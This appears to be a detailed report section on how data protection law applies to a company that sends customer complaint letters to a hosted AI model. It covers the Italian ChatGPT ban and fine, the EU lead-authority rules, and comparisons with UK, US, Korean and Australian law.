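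Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, pointed out the paradox that checking users' ages properly takes more AI and complicates the handling of personal data. One of Yoti's methods, for example, estimates a user's age from a selfie.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had gone ahead with the media campaign without agreeing the content, and it later treated the failure to carry out the campaign as a separate violation.

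### Which authority is in charge

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each authority is competent on its own territory. For cross-border processing, the lead authority under Article 56 is the one where the company has its main or only establishment in the EU. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and the EDPB settles the dispute if the lead authority doesn't accept their objections. In 2021, the EDPB used this procedure to make the Irish authority raise its fine on WhatsApp, and the final fine was €225 million.

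A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Italy could act alone. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment and became its lead authority.

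Under recital 36 of the GDPR, the controller's authority remains in the lead when a case involves both a controller and its processor. If policyholders in Belgium and France complained about the insurer's summaries, the Belgian authority would lead and the Irish one would take part as an authority concerned. Ireland would lead on anything OpenAI does as a controller, such as training on consumer chats.

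Article 66 also lets an authority that isn't in the lead take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. The Garante could try this if a similar problem arose, though it would have to show that the circumstances were exceptional.

### The €15 million fine and its annulment

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, twenty days before Ireland took the lead. It carried on regardless, held a hearing in April, and decided on 2 November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million and order a six-month publicity campaign. According to PPC Land (2026), it found that OpenAI had:

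- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach;
- identified no legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT;
- given people inadequate privacy information;
- had no system for verifying ages;
- not carried out the campaign ordered in 2023.

OpenAI asked the Rome court to annul the decision. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled both the fine and the campaign (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court examined only one of OpenAI's ten grounds, jurisdiction, because that was enough to decide the case.

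The court's reasoning, published on 28 May, relies on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. Under that opinion, if a company sets up or moves its main establishment while a case is pending, the case passes to the authority there. Competence can change this way until a final decision, and the Garante made its decision more than eight months after the Irish authority had taken over. The court also cited as support that other European authorities had sent their OpenAI files there.

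The Garante argued that the lead-authority system applies only to continuing infringements, and that the ones at issue had ended before the Irish company became OpenAI's establishment. The court answered that judges would then have to examine the infringement to find out who was allowed to investigate it. The Garante also invoked the principle that an act is governed by the law in force when it occurs. The court replied that only the facts had changed, not the law.

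The Garante's argument about finished infringements was stronger than this outcome suggests. According to a footnote in a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, pending cases should go to the lead authority for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". OpenAI's failure to report a breach in March 2023 was over long before February 2024, whereas its training arguably continued. The Garante could have kept the breach case while the Irish regulator took the training case. The court's rule is easier to apply and spares a company two parallel cases, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office. The court did not find that OpenAI had intended this.

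OpenAI won the case, which WSGR, the law firm that represented it, called a landmark. But nobody has ruled that OpenAI's early training was lawful, and the insurer should make that clear when it records what authorities and courts have decided about its provider's model.

The Garante said in March that it would read the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. No appeal had become public by early December 2026.

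### Whether the order reached API customers

The 2023 order limited the processing of personal data "through" ChatGPT and did not mention the API, as a machine translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* shows. OpenAI evidently read the order as covering only ChatGPT. Italian users reported in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the API was still running, as was Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model. The developer ndurner wrote that a colleague had tested a program that used the API and found it still working.

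These reports are informal, but they are consistent with each other and with OpenAI's announcement, which concerned only ChatGPT. In practice, the suspension did not stop customers from using the API.

The Garante's objection to how OpenAI had trained its models applied just as much to the same models behind the API. By 11 April the authority was requiring OpenAI's privacy notice to cover the service in all its forms ("ChatGPT, APIs, etc"). Italian companies kept access to the API only because the ban itself had not used those words.

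### What a similar order would do to a business

Economists used the Italian ban as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that open-source developers in Italy were 6.4% less productive during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub and found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

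These results are weak evidence of how a suspension would affect a company that has built a model into its software. A programmer who loses access to a chatbot can search the web, use Bing or hide his location, as some Italians did, but a complaint summariser can't produce anything without its model.

If an order cut off the insurer's provider for 28 days, about as long as Italy went without ChatGPT, some 37,000 complaints would arrive and the insurer would immediately need about 13 people to sort them by hand. It could instead open complaints in order of arrival, but then about 750 urgent ones would wait in the same queue as complaints about cracked windscreens.

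A second model solves most of this if the insurer chooses it carefully. Buying the same model from a cloud company might be enough, because an order addressed to OpenAI doesn't bind Microsoft, as Bing's continued availability suggests. But an authority that objected to the model itself could act against every company that offers it, so a model from a different developer is a safer backup. The insurer should run a few hundred letters through the backup every month, because one left unused for a year may no longer work.

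If the Belgian authority banned the insurer's own processing, a second model wouldn't help. The insurer needs a manual procedure for that case, even if it is only a keyword list and a rota.

The lead-authority system makes a ban on a provider less likely than in 2023, but a ban could now apply in many more countries. Italy's order applied only in Italy, and OpenAI could comply by blocking users there. An Irish order against OpenAI's Irish company could cover the whole EU.

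### The ChatGPT taskforce

After the Italian order, authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations into ChatGPT. The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate them. The taskforce's May 2024 report gave only "preliminary views" because the investigations were still going on.

Some of those views are also useful to customers. The taskforce did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. It also concluded that OpenAI could not use its terms to shift its responsibilities to users, for instance by making them responsible for what they type. The same reasoning would apply to an insurer that told policyholders not to mention illness and then blamed them when they did.

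By March 2026, only the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Soon after the Italian fine, an official at another authority had said that its decision was ready and would be published imminently.

### Ireland's supervision before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission mostly works by recommending changes before a product reaches the European market. Companies bring it their plans, or it approaches them. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries.

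Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek. Most cases ended in recommendations, according to its announcement of the report (Data Protection Commission (2026)). By May 2026, AI accounted for a quarter of the authority's contact with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Generative AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of all its contact with controllers.

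A company will probably agree to a supervision engagement if its lead authority asks for one, even though these engagements are labelled voluntary. The law firm Arthur Cox counts 498 of them with multinational technology companies in 2025, on AI and other subjects, and the authority started 57%.

Transparency was the most frequent problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had deliberately not told people about their AI systems, for example because fraudsters who knew about a system might evade it. The authority insisted that companies inform people before the processing starts and that explaining it later doesn't make up for failing to do so. An insurer may have good reasons to keep its fraud detection rules secret, but not to hide the fact that a model reads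 the letters.

The insurer could also email its provider to ask whether the Irish authority reviewed the product it is buying, what the authority recommended, and what the provider changed. The provider may decline to answer.

### The December statement on AI agents

On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission made public some of its discussions with companies about AI agents that people connect to their email or private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what their agents extracted from those messages. The Commission called this a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and obtained commitments that it won't happen, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026).

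The authority was concerned about both the people who use such agents and the people who write to them. If a policyholder connects an agent to her mailbox, it can read her messages and the replies from her insurer, physiotherapist and sister, who probably don't know it is there. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, such as health information, and talks on this and other issues continue.

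The statement does not name the companies or reproduce their commitments, so a customer can't tell whether its provider made one. It also covers only training. An employee of the insurer who connected a personal agent to the complaints mailbox would cause a data protection problem even if the agent's provider never trained on the mailbox's contents.

### The Belgian order against a chatbot app

The insurer's own authority, the Autorité de protection des données, has now ruled on training AI with users' conversations. On 17 November 2026, it announced in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* that it had ordered an app for creating personalised chatbots to comply with the GDPR. Users had complained that the company trained its AI on their conversations without a valid legal basis.

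The authority accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for training on ordinary content in conversations, because improving the chatbot's answers was a legitimate aim, the training was necessary for it, users could reasonably expect it, and the company had put safeguards in place. But the company needed explicit consent to use sensitive content, including text from which someone could infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religion, and it didn't have that consent. It had also told users too little about its use of both kinds of data.

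The company received a reprimand and has four months to bring its use of sensitive data into compliance. If it misses the deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two failings, so a month's delay on both would cost about €60,000. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

The announcement refers to the company's own AI model. It does not name the app, mention an underlying model from another company, or identify the controller and processor. The authority clearly held the app company responsible for the training, but the case offers no guidance on how responsibility is divided when an app sends its users' conversations to a hosted model.

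This partly helps the insurer, because an authority that accepts legitimate interests as a basis for training on ordinary chats would probably accept them for summarising a complaint about a late payment. Training on complaint letters is harder to justify, because someone who writes to her insurer is less likely than a chatbot user to expect it. The strict line on inferred health data also makes it risky to treat a mention of physiotherapy as ordinary personal data.

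Canadian regulators took a harder view of ChatGPT, finding in May 2026 that it had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reported. The finding doesn't carry over directly to Europe, because Canadian private-sector law depends mainly on consent, whereas the GDPR also allows companies to rely on legitimate interests.

### Is enforcement too weak?

The Cross-Border Data Forum's article sums up Europe's response to the launch of generative AI as a lot of noise and one fine, which did not survive. Critics can also cite the case against Amazon. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled the company's €746 million fine for its advertising practices. The court largely upheld the findings of violations but ruled that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

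Ireland's data protection authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*, but noyb calculated in 2025 that the authority had collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies. Other authorities rarely impose fines. Portugal's authority, for example, opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, worth €47,000 in total.

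Some of these figures make enforcement look weaker than it is. Most of the uncollected Irish fines are under appeal, so the 0.6% mainly reflects how slow the courts are. The count of one fine covers only ChatGPT's launch period. Italy fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, and it has fined the maker of Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

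Defenders of supervision point to changes companies made to their products. OpenAI gave people a privacy notice and an opt-out within weeks of the Italian ban, long before any fine. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters on what the model could reveal. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

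A fine five years later would not have produced these achievements. But supervision worked best when the authority could credibly threaten action such as a ban or a court case. The effect of supervision is also hard to judge from outside, because most of the evidence comes from the authority's own account of its work, and nobody can observe what the companies would have launched without it.

For a customer, the larger drawback is that supervision creates few public rules. The insurer could learn from a decision with reasons what counts as a lawful basis for training, or who is the controller when a provider monitors prompts for misuse. It learns nothing from a private recommendation to OpenAI. The Belgian decision imposed no fine, but it is more useful to the insurer than the Italian one because it separates ordinary data from sensitive data and explains why.

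### Cases against customers

In every case over chatbots or training, authorities acted against the companies that made or offered the service, not against an ordinary business that had sent its customers' data to a hosted model. Businesses that do this may still be at risk. National authorities handle many small cases that get little attention abroad, and the Danish reports about staff who paste data into chatbots show that such matters do reach them.

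Data protection authorities have already examined organisations that use outside software. The European Data Protection Supervisor ordered the European Commission to change how it used Microsoft 365, and Denmark's data protection authority looked into Kerteminde municipality's staff rules on AI before closing the case.

The case closest to the insurer's summariser predates ChatGPT. In 2022, Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) for using AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls. The software looked for signs of dissatisfaction and ranked the calls so that staff knew whom to call back first. The bank relied on legitimate interests, but it had not properly weighed them against its customers' rights, and it did not tell callers about the analysis or give them a real chance to object.

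Like the bank, the insurer ranks unhappy customers by machine and relies on the same legal basis. The bank's failings had little to do with its technology, so the insurer could repeat them even though it uses a language model to read letters, which is less intrusive than analysing voices. It can avoid them with a written balancing test, a sentence about the model beside the complaint form, and a way for people to send their letters straight to an employee.

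## The same use under British, American and other laws

Suppose the Belgian insurer has a British subsidiary and an American one that sells health insurance, and both want the complaint summariser. They could use the same software, but the legal work would differ. The British company would face rules similar to those in Belgium, with a few important differences, while the American one would have to work out which of several narrower laws applies to each letter.

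### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the act's data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. On 30 September, a new Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as regulator, with the same role and powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

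The British subsidiary still needs a data processing agreement and still has 72 hours to report a breach. If the Digital Omnibus extends the EU deadline to 96 hours, the group will have two deadlines.

Letters about illness are easier to handle in the UK than in Belgium. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition that lets an insurer process health data it needs to administer a claim or meet its obligations under an insurance policy. The subsidiary must still show that using the model is necessary and serves a substantial public interest, and it must keep a written policy on how it handles such data.

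The 2025 act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. A company can now rely on legitimate interests for a significant decision made without human involvement if it informs people and lets them contest the decision and demand human intervention. The stricter limits remain for decisions based on health data, so they could apply to a rating of the physiotherapy letter but not to a rating of a letter about a cracked windscreen.

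Since June 2026, companies must also acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. A letter objecting to AI reading the sender's post is such a complaint, even if the model rates it as low urgency.

### The ICO's view of who is controller

The ICO is more sceptical than the EDPB of providers that call themselves processors. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* (August 2024) covers "closed-access" models, which customers can use but not inspect or fundamentally change. The developer chooses the training data, the architecture and the safeguards, and these choices partly determine how the model later processes a customer's data. The ICO doubts that a customer who can't understand or influence these choices controls all the processing, and it considers joint controllership likely.

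Technology companies objected that they had too little influence over customers' use of their models to be controllers. The ICO kept its position that December, in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*. It also rejected the argument that a developer using a customer's data to improve its own models can remain a processor simply because the customer benefits too.

The ICO's argument is weak for a simple summariser, because the subsidiary decides what to send and why, as the Belgian insurer does. In its own example of a law firm that summarises documents with a language model, the ICO accepts that the firm decides the purpose and context. The argument is much stronger for misuse monitoring, because the customer cannot see the provider's classifiers or change its usage policy.

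Joint controllers need an arrangement dividing their duties, but the standard agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic treat the provider as a processor. The ICO accepts that a developer may be a processor if it gives the customer enough information to verify compliance. The subsidiary should therefore ask for that information, and keep its instruction, test results and settings as evidence of its own control.

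The regulator is preparing more detailed rules in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). DIGIT also reports that ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made or promised changes such as clearer information about how they process personal data.

### Sending British letters to an American provider

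For Belgian letters, the exporter is probably OpenAI Ireland. For British letters, OpenAI's data processing agreement makes the customer the exporter and OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco the importer, whichever OpenAI company signed the contract. The transfer relies on the EU's standard contractual clauses and the UK Addendum, a document from the ICO that adapts those clauses to British law.

The British subsidiary is therefore responsible for the transfer. Under the ICO's *Are we making a restricted transfer*, the transfer rules bind only the organisation that initiates the transfer, normally by choosing the recipient. If the subsidiary bought finished software that a British vendor had built on OpenAI, the vendor would have to comply instead. Freshfields' *UK ICO issues updated guidance on international transfers part 1* points out that in the EU, both the controller and the processor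 would have duties.

The ICO decides whether a transfer is restricted by where the recipient is established, not where its servers are. Sending a letter to an American company is a restricted transfer even if the company's server is in London, so selecting OpenAI's UK region wouldn't avoid the transfer rules. A letter sent to a separate British company's server in Virginia is not a restricted transfer.

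Before relying on the Addendum, the subsidiary must complete a transfer risk assessment (Freshfields' *UK ICO issues updated guidance on international transfers part 2*). Protection abroad must now be "not materially lower" than in the UK, a standard that replaced the EU's (techUK's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*). The group can't simply reuse the British assessment in Belgium. Assessments that followed the ICO's earlier guidance remain valid, but the ICO planned to revise the Addendum during 2026 (Slaughter and May's *Major update to ICO international transfers guidance* (2026)). The subsidiary should therefore check that it has the current version.

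The subsidiary could avoid the Addendum if its provider had joined the British extension of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, known as the data bridge.

### California's rules for service providers

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The closest is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to companies above certain thresholds for revenue or data. Under the Act, the customer is a "business" and a company that processes data on its behalf is a "service provider". The two must have a contract that limits what the service provider may do.

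OpenAI promises the following for data under the act:

- It will not sell personal data or share them for targeted advertising across different companies' services.
- It will use them only for the business purposes in the contract, and not outside its direct relationship with the customer.
- It will not combine them with data from other sources, unless the customer directs it to for a permitted purpose or the act otherwise allows it.

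If a policyholder also has a personal ChatGPT account, for example, OpenAI is not normally allowed to combine her complaint with her chats. If the business customer reasonably believes that OpenAI is breaking the act and the two can't resolve the problem, OpenAI must stop processing the affected data when the customer tells it to in writing.

California defines a sale broadly enough to include giving data in exchange for something valuable other than money, and OpenAI's offer of free tokens to customers who let it train on their traffic looks very much like such an exchange. In the data processing agreement, OpenAI promises to give nothing of value for customer data, and the customer promises not to do anything that would turn the arrangement into a sale. An engineer who switched on data sharing to get free tokens could therefore breach the contract and give Californians a right to opt out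 that nobody had told them about.

California law is more permissive about misuse monitoring. Its regulations let a service provider use personal data to detect security incidents and to protect against malicious or illegal activity, even if the contract doesn't mention this purpose. The provider doesn't have to claim that the monitoring serves only the customer.

Much of this may not matter to an insurer, because the act exempts most data collected to provide personal insurance, which federal financial privacy law covers, and health data covered by HIPAA. It is more relevant to a retailer using the same summariser, or to an insurer's job applicants. However, people can still sue over certain thefts of unencrypted data even if the financial exemption applies. If poor security let someone steal 1,000 letters containing policyholders' names and medical details from a car insurer, the policyholders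 could claim $107 to $799 each without proving a loss, or up to $799,000 in total.

### HIPAA and the business associate agreement

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main American law on health data. It covers health plans, most doctors and hospitals, and their "business associates", the companies that handle identifiable health data for them. The American subsidiary is covered because it sells health insurance. HIPAA would not cover a car insurer that received a letter about the same back operation, whereas the GDPR protects health data no matter who holds it.

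One of the Belgian insurer's hardest questions is easy to answer under HIPAA. A health plan may use patient data for its own operations without the patient's authorisation, and the definition of operations includes customer service and resolving grievances. The subsidiary can therefore summarise complaints without asking for consent, but it must normally limit the data it uses and sends to the minimum necessary.

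A US healthcare provider must sign a business associate agreement with the model's host before it sends the first letter. In 2016, Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a federal investigation that found, among other problems, that it had stored more than 3,000 people's data with a cloud company without such an agreement.

Eligible API customers can accept OpenAI's standard agreement in their account settings, without an enterprise contract. To be eligible, they need an established history of API use. Once HIPAA support is on, they can't switch it off themselves. OpenAI warns that accepting the agreement does not make the customer's application compliant.

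Each provider's agreement covers only certain features, and the two providers differ most on features that store data. The table draws on OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* and developer documentation, and on Anthropic's API documentation and *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for commercial customers*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Covered | Covered |
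| Overnight batches | Covered | Not covered |
| Files stored with the provider | Covered | Not covered |
| Saved conversations | The older Threads endpoint is covered; Conversations is not listed | Not covered |
| Web search | Only without live internet access, from a project with zero data retention | Covered, except for dynamic filtering |
| Outside tools connected through MCP | Data sent to them falls under their own terms | Not covered |

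A summariser that sends one letter and gets one answer works under either agreement. If the subsidiary wanted overnight batches, it would have to choose OpenAI. Programmers also need to keep real letters out of Anthropic's web console, because Anthropic's agreement excludes it.

HIPAA leaves providers considerable freedom within the agreement. An older version of OpenAI's agreement lets the company use health data for its own management and administration, as HIPAA allows. This gives OpenAI a simpler argument for monitoring misuse than it has under the GDPR. The same version caps OpenAI's liability at the higher of $1 million or three times the customer's annual fees. If an intruder copied a month's log of 40,000 letters from a small customer's account, the $1 million cap would come to $25 a letter.

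Notice of a theft could also come late, because HIPAA lets a business associate take up to 60 days if the delay is reasonable. In the earlier example, the provider confirmed the theft on 3 March, so it would have until 2 May at the latest. OpenAI's older agreement required a report "promptly after discovery", which is better but sets no fixed deadline.

### Why zero data retention is a different thing

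Zero data retention limits how long a provider holds data. A business associate agreement makes the provider legally responsible for protecting any health data it holds. A hospital with zero data retention but no such agreement would violate HIPAA as soon as it sent a patient's data in a prompt, because the provider receives the data even if it stores nothing. With only the agreement, the hospital could comply even if the provider kept prompts for weeks.

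OpenAI's older agreement covered API use only with zero retention. By January 2026, OpenAI allowed customers to use listed endpoints for health data "even if data is retained", provided their account had zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring (OpenAI, 2026). The older agreement excludes endpoints that store data, such as batches, so a customer that signed it should ask OpenAI which rule applies.

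Anthropic offers its HIPAA arrangement and zero data retention as alternatives, and tells customers with health data that they don't need both. The HIPAA arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. This is a fair reading of HIPAA, which sets no maximum storage period for patient data, but the subsidiary may prefer a provider that keeps less data. Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged material applies under either arrangement.

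A company can also avoid the agreement by removing 18 listed types of identifier, as long as it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data. This test is easier to meet than the EU's, and the village baker's letter might pass it even though the local newspaper reported the fire. An automatic detector alone isn't enough, because it misses too many identifiers.

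### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

American privacy law places few general limits on sending data abroad. The main exception is a national security rule that the Justice Department began to apply in April 2025. It restricts access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by companies and people with close links to them.

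For health data, the threshold is 10,000 people within twelve months. If the American subsidiary also received 40,000 complaints a month, each from a different person, it would reach that number in about eight days.

The rule bans some deals, such as selling the data, and restricts others, including supplier contracts such as one for DeepSeek's hosted API. The subsidiary could sign that contract only if it met federal security requirements designed to stop the supplier from getting data it could read or link to people. A hosted model needs the letter in readable form, so the restriction effectively bans this use.

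The rule applies even if policyholders consent or the subsidiary replaces names with placeholders. The subsidiary could still run a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers, as long as nobody covered by the rule could access the letters. It should ask its American provider whether any staff or contractors in the six countries can open stored prompts.

### South Korea

South Korean law treats a hosted model much as EU law does. A company that outsources processing must sign a written contract, supervise the supplier and name it publicly. In August 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission published a guide to generative AI that distinguishes between connecting to a hosted model, adapting a downloaded one and building one from scratch. The commission advises companies that use hosted models to specify the purposes of processing and each side's responsibilities in the licence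 or terms of use, and to choose business versions over consumer ones.

Sending data abroad normally requires separate consent. A company doesn't need that consent if the outsourcing is necessary to perform a contract with the person and the company discloses the details, such as the recipient and country. An insurer might struggle to show that a model's summary is necessary to perform the contract, as it would under the EU's contract basis.

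In April 2025 the Commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including prompts, to companies abroad without their consent or adequate disclosure. It told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had passed to a ByteDance affiliate. In 2023 the Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then less than $3,000, for being late to report the ChatGPT payment leak, which affected 687 users in South Korea.

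### Australia

Australia's Privacy Act doesn't divide companies into controllers and processors. An Australian insurer must instead decide whether it is "using" the letters through a supplier it effectively controls or "disclosing" them to someone else. If it discloses them to an American provider, it must normally take reasonable steps to ensure the provider follows Australian privacy principles, and it is generally liable if the provider breaks them. This makes the contract important, even though the act prescribes no standard form for it.

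The Australian regulator's October 2024 guidance on commercial AI products applies these principles to prompts and answers. The regulator tells organisations to check a product's suitability, security and data flows before they adopt it. It also recommends keeping personal data, especially sensitive data, out of public chatbots. The contractor in New South Wales put personal data into one a few months later, contrary to this advice.

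From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe certain automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty extends to software that does something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, even if an employee makes the decision. An urgency rating that determines whose treatment gets paid for first could well qualify. This test is simpler than the EU's, which depends on how strongly staff rely on a score, but the duty is only to disclose.

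Choosing OpenAI's South Korean or Australian region doesn't remove the rules on sending data abroad, because the model may still run elsewhere.

### The rules side by side

| Law | Provider's role | Contract | Sending data abroad | Retention | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processor, but disputed for misuse monitoring | Data processing agreement | Adequacy decision or standard contractual clauses | No longer than the purpose requires | Authority within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely |
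| UK GDPR | Processor or, in the ICO's view, often a joint controller | Data processing agreement; joint controllers need an arrangement | UK Addendum with a risk assessment, or the data bridge | No longer than the purpose requires | Regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely |
| California | Service provider | Must bar selling, most combining and unrelated uses | No general limit, but the bulk data rule applies | No longer than reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose | People within 30 days, for certain data |
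| HIPAA | Business associate | Business associate agreement | No general limit, but the bulk data rule applies | No maximum; return or destroy at the end if feasible | Provider tells customer within 60 days; customer tells patients within 60 days |
| South Korea | Outsourced processor | Written contract, with the supplier named publicly | Separate consent, or disclosure if the outsourcing is necessary for a contract | Destroy when no longer needed | People within 72 hours; regulator too in more serious cases |
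| Australia | No separate processor role | No prescribed form | Reasonable steps, and liability for the recipient | Destroy or de-identify when no longer needed | Assess within 30 days; notify promptly if serious harm is likely |
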